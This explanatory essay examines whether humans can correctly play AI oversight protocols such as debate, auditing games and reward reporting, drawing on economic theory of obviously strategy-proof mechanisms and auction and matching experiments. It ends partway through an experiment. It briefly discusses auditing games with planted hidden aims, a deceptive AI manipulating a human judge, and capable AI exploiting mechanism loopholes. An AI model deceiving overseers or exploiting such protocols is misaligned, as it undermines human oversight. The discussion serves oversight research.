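# Designing debate and oversight protocols that non-expert humans can play correctly

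## What oversight protocols ask of the people in them

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. A model may write code that its supervisors cannot follow, or reach a conclusion after dozens of small decisions that nobody watched, and someone still has to judge whether the result is any good. Several proposed solutions are games in the economist's sense. A protocol, which economists usually call a mechanism, sets who may do what and when, and what outcome follows. People play these games alongside the AI systems by judging debates, searching models for hidden aims, or reporting what they value and believe.

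The arguments for these protocols, including the mathematical proofs, usually assume that the people in them do their part well. But economists have found that people often miss the best strategy, even in mechanisms designed so that the best strategy is always to be honest. Whether an oversight protocol can tolerate such mistakes depends on what it needs from each person, which varies considerably between protocols.

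### Debate, auditing games and reward reporting

In debate, as *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point on which the debaters still disagree, rather than consider every possible destination. Irving and colleagues hope that telling the truth is the best way to win, even on questions far beyond the judge's own ability. This depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and on the judge getting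 the last small question right.

An auditing game is an exercise in which one team plants a flaw or a hidden aim in a model and a second team, who do not know what it is, try to find it. The result is easy to score because the first team knows the answer. If auditors keep finding planted flaws, developers have some reason to trust the same methods on a model whose flaws nobody planted. The strength of that reason depends on how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones, and on whether auditors work as carefully in routine use as they did in the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, doubts that they will by default. *Cognitive Science*, one of its research agendas, says that an auditor in routine use might see a stream of cases that are nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare bad one. The auditor may also be reading unfamiliar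 code.

Reward reporting is the simplest arrangement. People state preferences, ratings or probabilities, and developers use those answers to build the reward that trains an AI system. For example, a rater might pick the better of two chatbot replies. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe the general scheme, in which developers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the answers, and optimise the AI system to do well by that model. Developers hope the resulting system will act on human values that nobody could have written down as rules. If people could answer every such question reliably and accurately, the only uncertainties left would be in the machine learning, but Irving and Askell do not believe people can.

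### The vocabulary of games

In a game, each player has actions to choose from. Rock-paper-scissors has two players with three actions each. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player might reach. In a two-round match, one strategy is to open with rock, then play paper after a tie and rock after a win or a loss. A payoff is a number for how much a player wants an outcome, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Debate is zero-sum, like rock-paper-scissors, because whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

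A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only her own. If everybody drives on the left, nobody does better by moving to the right. Everybody driving on the right is also an equilibrium, so a visitor who doesn't know the local custom can't use the concept to work out which side to drive on. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, expecting the other to make the best reply, and the other does. In the textbook case, a large firm fixes its output and a smaller rival then adjusts.

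A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. Suppose an odd number of colleagues vote on whether to buy tea or coffee. If the others split evenly, a tea drinker's vote for tea decides the result, and if they don't, her vote changes nothing. She can see that voting for tea never hurts her, even if she knows nothing about her colleagues. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof when reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for every participant, as it is in this vote. If juice is added to the ballot, the vote is no longer strategy-proof, because a juice drinker with few allies may do better to vote for tea to keep coffee out. People may fail to notice that honesty is best even when a mechanism is strategy-proof, and economists have since defined a stricter property, obvious strategy-proofness, for mechanisms in which the best strategy is easier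 to recognise.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that honest and correct play is a dominant strategy for both debaters in its protocol. This improves on an earlier protocol that had only a Stackelberg guarantee: against any dishonest strategy the other debater had some winning reply, but the reply could depend on that strategy in complicated ways. The word "play" is easy to misread here, because the players are the two AI systems. The theorem does not cover the best strategy for the human, who is not a player.

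### A player, or a source of judgements

Li and colleagues model the human as an oracle, a function that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. Debate theory has modeled the judge this way from the start. For their formal argument in 2018, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a fast algorithm that takes a statement and returns true or false. Such a function has no payoff or interests, and nobody can bribe or bore it. A human judge gets an instruction instead of a payoff, something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

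People can also be players, who gain more from some actions than from others. Examples include a human debater in an experiment whom the researchers reward for winning, and an auditor deciding whether to spend another hour on a model that looks fine. Raters can easily become players too. Suppose two people score a chatbot's reply out of 10 and the developer takes the average. One of them thinks the reply deserves a 6 and knows the other will give it a 2. Her honest score would make the average 4, but she can bring it to the 6 she wants by giving a 10.

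Other models of oversight give the human different roles. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) make her the designer, who sets the rewards and permissions, while all the strategic agents are AI systems with unknown aims and abilities. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) starts from the most common situation in deployment, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. She usually has a stake in that decision because she has to live with the result.

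For a player, "playing correctly" therefore means choosing the action that best serves her own ends, while for a source of judgements it means answering accurately. The two can require different actions even in a very simple case.

Suppose experimenters promise a debate judge £10 if she names the debater who was in fact right. After reading the transcript, she thinks there is a 70% chance that Alice is right and a 30% chance that Bob is. A vote for Alice is then worth £7 to her on average, and a vote for Bob £3. She has nobody to outguess, so her best strategy is to vote for the debater she believes. Now suppose Bob was right and Alice was merely fluent. The judge has played perfectly and still returned the wrong verdict. Raising the bonus to £1,000 would not change her vote, because the hard part was working out who was right.

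A bonus can still get a judge to put in more effort. If a second reading would raise her chance of being right from 60% to 75%, a £10 bonus for a correct answer makes that reading worth £1.50 to her, and she will skip it if she values her time more highly. Incentives therefore affect accuracy by changing how much attention a judge gives the task, but they help much less if she would make the same mistake on the third reading as on the first.

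The bonus also requires an answer key, which experimenters have but real overseers mostly don't. An obvious substitute is to pay the judge for agreeing with other judges. But then she has to vote strategically, because her best vote depends on what she expects the others to say. If she notices a flaw that she thinks they will miss, she can expect to lose money by voting honestly.

Accuracy is harder to define for reports of preference, because there is no simple fact to check them against. Irving and Askell suggest using the answer a person would give if she had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and her biases pointed out to her, a standard philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They add that it may not work well for real people. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues are more sceptical in their 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. They describe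 human values as latent, dependent on context and changing over time, and note that an irrelevant third option can shift a person's choice between two others. A sincere rater can still give an answer that mostly reflects how somebody framed the question.

Theories of simple mechanisms apply directly to the first meaning of correct play, because they are about people who know what they want but fail to see which action gets it. They help with the second meaning only where the rules themselves confuse people. Debate has at least one such rule. In the version of Irving and colleagues, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. They worry that a judge will find this unintuitive and go on believing the opponent's other, more convincing point. That judge may be weighing the evidence sensibly by everyday standards, but she is not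 judging the game the theorists analysed. A clearer rule or a better explanation could fix this, but neither would help a judge who cannot tell whether the final step of a proof is valid.

### How the question reached AI safety

Irving and Askell wrote their 2019 paper to ask for help. They argued that experiments were needed to find out whether people give good answers to the questions used in alignment methods, and that most safety researchers had no training in running such experiments. No AI system of the time could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so they proposed replacing the AI debaters with people, one arguing for the truth and the other lying, to test whether the honest strategy wins.

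Irving and Askell worried most that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. A judge who gives up her biases once somebody points them out could reach better answers than she ever would alone, but one who accepts whatever confirms her views would teach the debaters to cater to those views. They guessed that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it, though they acknowledged that this was only intuition. The region between failure and success might be very wide, or the threshold might differ from question to question.

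One of their informal trials shows that a judge can fail for reasons that have little to do with motive. Two debaters argued a question from theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who picked the one who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected the mistake. For a second debate, on quantum computing, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript afterwards. Two informal debates on different questions prove very little, and Irving and Askell did not offer the second as real data, but the results suggest that rules about who may speak may affect whether judges choose correctly.

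They also saw that such experiments are hard to interpret, because judges have to cope with debaters who are very good at winning, and a good record against clumsy human liars is weak evidence that they can. More hopefully, they pointed to forecasting research in which brief training in probability improved people's predictions for a year or two, and asked whether researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

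In a later paper making the case, *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, observe that human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing training data and collecting preferences to auditing models and overseeing them at work. They list five bottlenecks. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context, their values differ and conflict, their attention is limited, their counterfactual reasoning (about what would happen if things were different) is limited, and they struggle to verify work that takes expertise they lack. Most of these make it harder to answer accurately. The fourth is probably closest to what economists study in strategy-proof mechanisms, where people often have trouble with contingent reasoning, which means working out the best action for each possible case when they don't yet know which one holds.

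UK AISI put a version of the question to economists in August 2025, among the research areas for The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million for AI alignment and control research. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes a section on bounded rationality, the limits on attention, memory, calculation and reasoning that keep an agent from making the choice that theory predicts. Much alignment theory models these limits as a shortage of computing power. UK AISI asks whether modelling them differently would give the debate game different equilibria.

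The agents in question are chiefly AI systems rather than fallible human judges. UK AISI's stated aim is to predict how powerful AIs will behave, and it looks to behavioural economics for ideas about where that behaviour might depart from optimal play. Human limits are a secondary concern. Researchers might consider cases in which the principal (whoever delegates the task) and the agent are both bounded, the principal much more so. In the part on persuasion, where a deceptive AI tries to manipulate the human, UK AISI also asks how far the standard model would still apply given bounded rationality and errors.

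UK AISI discusses human error fully in its cognitive science agenda, where it describes getting good training signals from flawed raters as "a mechanism design problem". The remedies it wants tested include weighting ratings by confidence, pooling ratings from several people, letting raters talk first and giving them AI assistants. These are mostly ways of getting better information from people who are trying to help. The raters in the problem as stated have no payoffs of their own, so they are again sources of judgement, though now fallible ones. Neither agenda discusses economists' work on which mechanisms people find easy to play.

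## When a best strategy is easy to recognise

That work grew out of a puzzle about two auctions that are nearly the same game in theory. In both, a bidder does best by acting on what the object is worth to her, but laboratory subjects do so much more often in one than in the other. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, the economist Shengwu Li (2017) proposed a definition that distinguishes the two auctions, and most later work on simple mechanisms tightens, loosens or criticises that definition.

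### One bidder in two auctions

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each bidder hands in a bid that nobody else sees. The highest bidder wins the object but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth $10 to one bidder, so that winning it for $7 leaves her $3 better off. Her profit depends on her own bid and on the highest bid among her rivals:

| Highest rival bid | She bids $9 | She bids $10 | She bids $11 |
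|---|---|---|---|
| $7.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| $9.50 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $10.50 | 0 | 0 | −$0.50 |
| $12.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. In every row, bidding $10 does at least as well as the other two bids. If she bids $9, she misses a bargain when the best rival bid is $9.50, and if she bids $11, she makes a loss when it is $10.50. The same reasoning applies to any other bid, so bidding $10 is a dominant strategy.

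To see this, she has to read the table row by row. If she reads down the columns instead, she finds that a $10 bid might leave her with nothing while an $11 bid might earn her $3, so the higher bid looks tempting. Li quotes three experimental economists who said in 1987 that the case against bidding slightly too much is "far from obvious from the sealed bid procedure".

In an ascending clock auction, the price starts at zero and rises in small steps. At each price, every bidder still in the auction either stays or leaves for good. When only one remains, she wins and pays the price at which her last rival left. Choosing when to leave is much like choosing a sealed bid, and the best plan is again to stay until the price reaches $10 and then leave.

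This time the bidder can see which choice is best without a table. Suppose the price is $6. If she leaves, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at $10, at worst she still gets nothing, and she may win at a profit. If the price has reached $11, leaving still gets her nothing, and the best she can hope for by staying is to win at a loss of $1. At every price, the worst result of the right choice is at least as good as the best result of the wrong one.

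### The definition

Li builds the definition on that comparison. Two strategies may prescribe the same actions for a while and then part ways. An earliest point of departure is a decision that a player could reach under either strategy, and at which they first prescribe different actions. A strategy S is obviously dominant if, for every alternative S′ and at every earliest point of departure between them,

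max u(S′, z) ≤ min u(S, z)

Here u is the player's payoff, and z stands for everything she neither controls nor knows at that point, including the other players' moves and chance events. The maximum and minimum each run over all values of z still possible. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever her preferences.

Ordinary dominance requires only that u(S′, z) ≤ u(S, z) for each z, with the same z on both sides, which means comparing the strategies row by row in the table. Obvious dominance requires the recommended strategy at its worst z to do at least as well as the deviation at its best z. This is much harder to satisfy, and any strategy that satisfies it is also dominant in the ordinary sense.

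The order of moves matters because it determines which outcomes are still possible when a player has to choose. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction makes her only decision without knowing her rivals' bids, which could all be close to zero. When the price in an ascending clock auction reaches $6, a bidder already knows that she won't win for $3, and she knows exactly what she gets if she leaves.

A mechanism can therefore become harder to play correctly when the designer replaces it with one in which people report their preferences and a computer plays for them. Economists usually assume that this replacement loses nothing. But it turns the clock auction into a sealed-bid auction, which is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof (OSP).

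OSP mechanisms also give some protection against collusion, because no group of participants can deviate together and leave every member strictly better off. Li proves this by considering the member who deviates first. At that moment, the best she can get by deviating is no better than the worst she could get by sticking to her strategy, so she can't end up strictly better off, whatever her partners do afterwards.

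### Who can recognise an obviously dominant strategy

Li proves two theorems that show what the definition means beyond the auction example. One describes a person who can't reason by cases.

Suppose a player chooses left or right while a rival makes a hidden choice. She ranks the four possible prizes A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Left leads to A or C, and right leads to B or D. If left earns A whenever right would have earned B, and C whenever right would have earned D, then left is dominant. If instead left earns C whenever right would have earned B, and A whenever right would have earned D, left is no longer dominant, yet each move still leads to the same two prizes. A player who knows which prizes each move can lead to, but not which of them go with the same hidden choice, can't tell the two games apart.

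Li calls two games indistinguishable for a player if her decisions and actions match in both, she could experience them in the same sequences, and each sequence could end in the same outcomes. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant in a game if and only if it is dominant, in the ordinary sense, in every game the player can't distinguish from that one.

Li (2019) gives the full proof of one direction in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. If the worst-against-best comparison fails somewhere, Li builds a lookalike game in which the other players' moves follow a hidden script. The script leads to the worst case of the player's strategy if she sticks to it, and to the deviation's best case if she deviates. She can't tell this game from the original, but her strategy is not the best one in it. For the other direction, suppose a deviation does better than her strategy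 in some lookalike game. The better and worse outcomes are both possible from the same point in the original game, so the comparison fails there too.

A third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, resembles a second-price auction because in both a bidder either wins at a price no higher than her bid or pays nothing. In a third-price auction it can be worth bidding more than the object's value, so a person who confuses the two may overbid in a second-price auction even though she reasons correctly about the game she has in mind. Many behavioural theories assume that people understand the rules but misjudge their opponents. Such theories can't explain mistakes in a strategy-proof mechanism, because a dominant strategy is best whatever the opponents do. Li's theory attributes these mistakes to people misunderstanding the rules.

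### What an organiser has to promise

Li's other theorem is about trust. Mechanism design usually assumes that the organiser will follow the announced rules, but participants often can't check. An auctioneer who opens a sealed bid of $10 could invent a rival bid of $9.99 and charge the winner that. The winner would never find out, and if she suspects it, bidding her true value is no longer her best plan. In a clock auction, the auctioneer can also invent rivals to push up the price, but the bidder's best plan is still to stay in until the price reaches $10, however many of her rivals are real.

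Li models an organiser who talks to each participant in private and can make her only those promises whose breach she might detect from her own exchanges and the final outcome. A rule for choosing outcomes can work under such promises if and only if some obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanism implements it. Such a promise commits the organiser only to running one of a set of games that the participant can't tell apart, so her strategy has to be best in all of them. Obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that meet this condition.

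The participants' best plan stays best even if the organiser cheats, but the organiser may still want to cheat. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes Akbarpour and Li's separate work on this problem. They call a mechanism credible if its organiser can't gain from breaking the rules in ways that participants can't detect. An optimal auction can't be credible, strategy-proof and static (over in a single round of bids) all at once. The ascending auction is the only optimal auction that is both credible and strategy-proof.

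### What else people may be unable to do

Li's player can't reason by cases, but she knows every decision she may face later and can plan them all now. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, point out that this assumption makes chess look easy. Suppose White can always force a win, which nobody has established. The worst outcome of a winning strategy is then a win, and no deviation can do better, so the strategy is obviously dominant even though it is hard to find.

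Their second example is a game in which two people divide 100 numbered objects. On each turn a player may take an object on offer and leave, or pass. Suppose a player wants object 100 most and object 1 next, and her first offer is object 1. Passing is obviously dominant, because the rules guarantee that she won't end up with anything worse than object 1. But she may wait dozens of moves before she gets object 100 or another chance at object 1, and she has to trace the rules through all of them to know that passing is safe.

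Pycia and Troyan therefore vary how far ahead people can plan. Their test compares the worst result of a planned action with the best result of any other action, assuming that anything can happen beyond the planning horizon, including any later choice by the player herself. If she can plan all her future moves, the test is the same as Li's definition. They call a mechanism one-step simple if it passes when she can plan only one move ahead. Chess and the game with 100 objects both fail this version of the test.

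In a clock auction, a bidder can recognise her best strategy by looking one step ahead. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) gives the example of a bidder who values an object at $40 as the price rises by $1 at a time. At $2, she compares leaving now with staying for one more step and leaving at $3. Staying can't lose her anything and might earn her $38, so she stays. She repeats the calculation at each new price and so stays until $40 without having to plan that far ahead.

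Some people may not be able to predict even their own next move. A clock bidder like this has no safe choice at $2, because she might get carried away and stay in until $60. Pycia and Troyan call a mechanism strongly obviously strategy-proof if it is safe even for her. They show that in such mechanisms each person in effect moves once and chooses from a menu, as when a customer accepts or refuses a shop's posted price.

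Each tightening can limit what a designer can achieve. A seller who posts prices can't guarantee that the object goes to the person who values it most, because there are no bids to reveal who that is. A mechanism that only requires people to plan one step ahead can guarantee this. In single-object auctions and other settings where each person is either included or excluded, every outcome rule with an OSP mechanism also has a one-step simple one.

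Other theories keep the long planning horizon and change the comparison. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Linchen Zhang, 2026) describes one by Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin that allows people some reasoning by cases. A person sorts the possibilities into groups and, within each group, compares the worst outcome of one strategy with the best outcome of another. With a single group this is obvious dominance, and with a separate group for every possibility it is ordinary dominance. Two groups aren't enough for the sealed bidder to recognise that her honest bid is best. Even if she considers only rival bids below $10, her honest bid might earn her a few cents and a bid of $11 might earn her nearly $10. She needs something close to a separate group for each row of the table.

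In 2020, Troyan and Morrill asked instead which lies people are likely to notice. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022) describe Troyan and Morrill's test in *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade*. A lie is obvious if its best case beats the best case of honesty, or if its worst case beats the worst case of honesty. In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder who values the object at $10 and bids $10 makes no profit even in her best case, but she might make $6 if she bids $4, so that lie is obvious. When several identical items are for sale and every winner pays the highest losing bid, a bidder can also profit from lying, but no lie is obvious under this test.

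This standard is looser than strategy-proofness, while Li's is stricter. A designer who uses it is counting on people not to find the profitable lies that remain. That may be reasonable with human participants, but it looks much less safe when a capable AI system is playing, because the theory explicitly assumes players with limited reasoning.

*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) addresses a different burden: having to guess what other people think about you. Suppose a mediator caps the price of a bicycle at $50. The seller names a price up to that cap, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer's decision is trivial. The seller has no dominant strategy, because her best price depends on how much the buyer is likely to pay, but she doesn't need a view about anything else. If instead both write down a price at the same time and trade when the buyer's is higher, the seller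 needs to predict the buyer's number, which depends on what he expects hers to be, and so on. Börgers and Li call a mechanism strategically simple if a view about other people's preferences, plus certainty that they are rational, is enough to work out your best choice. Strategically simple mechanisms include every strategy-proof mechanism and many others.

All these standards either pass or fail a mechanism, whereas Nagel and Saitto's *A Measure of Complexity for Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* ranks mechanisms by complexity. In Zhang's simplified account, the method first merges a player's successive decisions if she learns nothing relevant between them. It then removes, one at a time, any action whose best result is no better than the worst result of another remaining action. The mechanism's complexity is the largest number of actions left at any decision, so a score of 1 means that only one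 action is left at every decision. A designer can use the ranking to look for the least complex mechanism when no OSP mechanism exists.

### The price of the requirement

Such cases include some of the most widely used mechanisms. In school admissions, the deferred acceptance procedure produces a stable assignment, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. Each student applies to their favourite school, each school provisionally holds the best applicants it has room for, and rejected students apply to the next school on their lists until no one is rejected. Submitting an honest list is a dominant strategy for students.

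Ranking schools honestly is not obviously dominant. A student who honestly ranks three schools A, B, C may end up at C, but she may get into B if she puts it first. Replacing sealed bids with a clock fixes this problem in auctions. According to Pycia and Troyan, Ashlagi and Gonczarowski showed in 2018 that no order of questioning students fixes it for school choice, except in very restricted settings. Li proved that top trading cycles, a procedure in which people who each own one object swap along chains of mutual benefit, has no OSP version with three or more people.

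Designers can at least check whether a particular rule has an obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanism. Golowich and Li (2021), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, found that this is about as hard as checking whether the rule has a strategy-proof one. A computer can do either check in a reasonable time if the rule is given as a full table of outcomes.

Sometimes a designer shouldn't choose a simple mechanism even when one is available. Li and Dworczak (2024) show that a designer who gives unsophisticated participants a confusing mechanism can no longer predict what they will do, but may still end up better off than with a simple one, however they resolve their confusion, though the participants may not prefer it.

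### Hard games that count as simple

In October 2026, Zhang raised a more basic objection, which is that the worst-against-best comparison often fails to track how hard a game is.

Shortening the planning horizon deals with the awkward example of chess, but Zhang shows that it doesn't work for Sudoku. By all of these standards, Sudoku is still as easy as choosing between an apple and an orange. A puzzle with a unique solution can be treated as a one-player game in which the player receives 1 for the correct grid and 0 for any other. With no opponents and no luck, each grid's worst case is also its best case. The correct grid is therefore strongly obviously dominant, and the puzzle gets the lowest possible complexity score on Nagel and Saitto's measure. Filling in one cell at a time changes neither result.

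Sudoku is hard because the solver has to find one correct grid among an enormous number of wrong ones, even though she doesn't have to consider what anybody else might do. The player in Li's theory never has to do this kind of search, because Li assumes that she already knows what each of her strategies might lead to.

Zhang also gives an example of the opposite error. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10. Each receives $1 for every unit of her own number and $20 for every unit of the other player's. Whatever the other player does, raising your number by one earns you one dollar more, so 10 is the best choice. Yet 10 is not obviously dominant, because it pays only $10 if the other player picks 0, while 3 pays $203 if the other player picks 10. Zhang proves that no rearrangement of the moves makes this game OSP, and its complexity score is 11, the highest possible for a one-shot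 game with eleven options.

If the other player's number is worth only $1 per unit, there is an OSP version in which the two players take turns raising their numbers. The weight on the other player's number affects whether an OSP version exists, but not what anyone should do.

The number game is probably the more serious problem for Li's theory. Chess and Sudoku show that a mechanism can be OSP and still be hard for other reasons, which is consistent with the theory. The number game suggests that people can recognise a dominant strategy in a way the theory doesn't cover. The player doesn't need to go through the cases, because the other player's contribution cancels when she compares one number with the next.

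### Comparing neighbours

Zhang develops that approach into a theory. The main example is another sealed-bid second-price auction, with bids in whole dollars from $0 to $7 and no sale if the highest bids tie. For a bidder who values the object at $3.50, the dominant bid is $4, the lowest bid above her value.

Suppose she is thinking of bidding $7. To see that $4 is better, she has to consider three cases, in which the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. In each, $7 wins at a price above her value and $4 doesn't win. Comparing bids a dollar apart is easier. Bids of $3 and $4 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is exactly $3, and then the $4 bid wins and earns her $0.50. Bids of $4 and $5 differ in result only if the highest rival bid is exactly $4, and then the $5 bid wins and loses her $0.50. She does better to raise any bid below $4 by a dollar and to lower any bid above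 $4 by a dollar. Repeating this takes her to $4 from any starting bid, and she never has to think about more than one case at a time.

The general definition first specifies which strategies are neighbours, such as bids one dollar apart. One strategy improves on another if it does at least as well in every case and strictly better in some. A mechanism is local improvement solvable if a participant who keeps moving to an improving neighbour until none is left always ends at a dominant strategy, whatever her preferences and starting strategy. Each move does at least as well in every case as the last, so the final strategy also improves on the first, and every mechanism with this property is strategy-proof. Some strategy-proof mechanisms lack the property. Suppose a person has three options in a row that pay 1, 0 and 2. If she starts at the first and looks only at its neighbour, she stays there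 and never finds the third, which pays the most.

The number game passes this test, since a number one higher is always better. Sudoku fails it, because correcting one of two wrong cells still leaves a wrong grid that scores nothing, and the solver gets no sign that she is getting closer. Chess fails for a related reason, as a smaller game shows. The left door leads to a room with a £10 box and an empty box, and the right door to a room with a £5 box and an empty box. A player knows all this, but she plans to go right and take the £5, and her plan for the left room is to pick the empty box. If she changes only the door, she gets nothing, and if she changes only her choice of box on the left, she still gets £5 because she never goes there. She has to correct both mistakes at once to get £10. In chess, too, correcting one bad move may lead to a position in which the player has planned another.

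Some mechanisms that have no OSP version, including deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, also pass Zhang's test. In these mechanisms, two lists are neighbours if they differ only by a swap of two adjacent entries. If a student has B directly above C and swaps them, the only possible effect is that she gets C instead of B, so she should list them in the order she prefers. By repeating this comparison with other adjacent pairs, she can put her whole list in order of preference.

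This holds only if every such swap matters in some possible case. Suppose a student knows that she will choose second among four schools, and prefers them in the order A, B, C, D. If she has written A, C, D, B, moving B up one place changes nothing, because she will certainly get one of the top two schools on her list. The other two swaps make her worse off. No single swap helps, but if another student takes A first, she gets C when she could have had B.

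How much the theory explains depends on which strategies count as neighbours. If every strategy is a neighbour of every other, Sudoku passes the test too. Zhang takes neighbours from the way a mechanism presents its options, and acknowledges that this doesn't establish which comparisons people make. The theory also doesn't measure how hard each comparison is or predict which way people will err. For example, it doesn't explain why bidders in second-price auctions tend to bid too much rather than too little.

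It offers a rival explanation for the puzzle about the two auctions. At a price of $6, a clock bidder compares two neighbouring bids by choosing between leaving now and staying until $7. A sealed bidder could make the same comparison, but nothing prompts her to. The clock therefore changes both the order in which people act and the comparisons they are prompted to make, so better bidding in clock auctions is evidence for either theory. If Li is right, designers need to change the order in which people act, which they generally can't do for rules like deferred acceptance, whereas if Zhang is right, they can sometimes keep the rules and change only the presentation, for instance by collecting sealed bids and then running a clock to determine the winner while the bidders watch.

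## What people do when honesty is the best strategy

In 1987 the economists John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin ran the sealed-bid second-price auction and the clock auction in a laboratory. Bidders in the clock auction mostly dropped out near the price the object was worth to them, while bidders in the sealed-bid auction tended to bid above that price. Li points out that the experiment had only two groups of bidders in each auction. Much larger experiments have since found the same gap, and economists now argue mainly about what causes it.

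### Bidding above value

Subjects in these experiments bid for a sum of money. The experimenter tells each bidder privately how much she will receive if she wins, so anyone who bids more than that is plainly bidding too much. These private values also keep the two auctions equivalent. The economics website EconPort explains that if part of an object's value is common to all the bidders and nobody knows it exactly, as with an oil field, people in a clock auction can learn something by watching others drop out.

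Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions*, described the two auctions' failure to match as systematic. In their second-price auctions, 62% of bids were above value, 30% were within five cents of it, and 8% were below.

A bidder who overbids may go a long time without noticing her mistake. Suppose the object is worth $10 to her and she bids $12. This hurts her only if the highest rival bid falls between $10 and $12. If that bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $20, it lands there one time in ten, and she then loses $1 on average. Overbidding therefore costs her an average of 10 cents an auction, while an honest bid would earn her $2.50. She still earns $2.40 on average, and may even credit that profit to bidding aggressively.

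Experience doesn't reliably stop people from overbidding. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a re-analysis of Kagel and Levin's data, shows that people overbid just as often in later rounds. The auctions still became more efficient, because the overbids became more similar in size. If everybody bids $2 too much, the person who values the object most still wins, but she pays $2 more than she would if everybody bid their true value.

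Bidding in an ascending auction is one kind of experience that helps. *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* (Harstad, 2000) found that people who had done this later bid closer to their values in a second-price auction. According to Zhang, Harstad attributed a little of this improvement to people learning to consider prices one at a time, and most of it to their learning that overbidding loses money.

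### Applicants who misreport

Some people depart from the honest strategy even when they have far more at stake than laboratory bidders, who play for a few dollars after a few minutes of instruction and may not try very hard. Medical graduates in the United States rank hospitals for their first training posts, and a central clearinghouse assigns them by a version of deferred acceptance, under which an honest ranking is their best strategy. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, found that some students still tried to game the match. When researchers gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task for money, immediately after the real match, 23% misreported their preferences.

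Outside experiments, researchers can rarely tell whether applicants rank their options honestly, because they don't know what the applicants want. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) avoided this problem by studying admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, where applicants could rank the same programme with and without funding. Some ranked a programme higher without funding than with it, which is hard to explain as an honest preference because the funding had no conditions.

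The method catches only the most blatant cases. As Hassidim and colleagues note in a related paper, *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* (2016), it misses an applicant who puts her second-favourite programme first. Surveys don't make up for this, because applicants' answers reveal fewer blatant misreports than their actual lists do.

Some untrue lists may not be mistakes. According to *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026), Chen and Pereyra showed in 2019 that students may leave selective schools off their lists even under a strategy-proof procedure. If a school would certainly have rejected a student, leaving it out doesn't affect where she is placed. But leaving it out can't help her either, and it can hurt her if she is wrong about her chances. For example, a student who is sure she will be rejected, but actually has a 5% chance of getting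 in, gives up that chance by not listing the school.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, might also make an untrue list reasonable. Suppose a student has a 10% chance at her favourite school and is sure of a place at another she likes nearly as much. If she lists the favourite first, she will probably spend months hoping for it and then be rejected. If she dreads that enough, she may prefer to list the safe school first. The proof that honesty is dominant assumes that people care only about where they end up, but she also cares about how that compares with what she hoped for.

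Misreports also affect other people, because someone else gets the place that the misreporting applicant would have won. Hassidim and colleagues expect these effects to be larger if sought-after applicants misreport and smaller if weaker applicants do.

### Li's three pairs of games

Experiments with money prizes remove some of these other motives, because the experimenter can assume that people prefer more money to less. Li used such prizes to test whether people choose better in obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanisms, in which even someone who can't reason case by case can see that the honest choice is best. In the experiment, 144 Ohio State University students played in groups of four. It compared three pairs of games, each with one OSP version and one that was only strategy-proof.

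The first pair was the second-price auction and the clock auction. Bidders' values ranged from $10 to $130, and each group played ten rounds of one format.

The second pair changed the rules so that nobody could rely on having seen the auction before. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if her bid exceeded the second-highest by more than X, a hidden amount between $0 and $3. If she won, she paid the second-highest bid plus X. In the clock version, the price rose by another X once only one bidder remained, and she won only if she stayed in until it stopped. Bidding one's value is still the best strategy in both.

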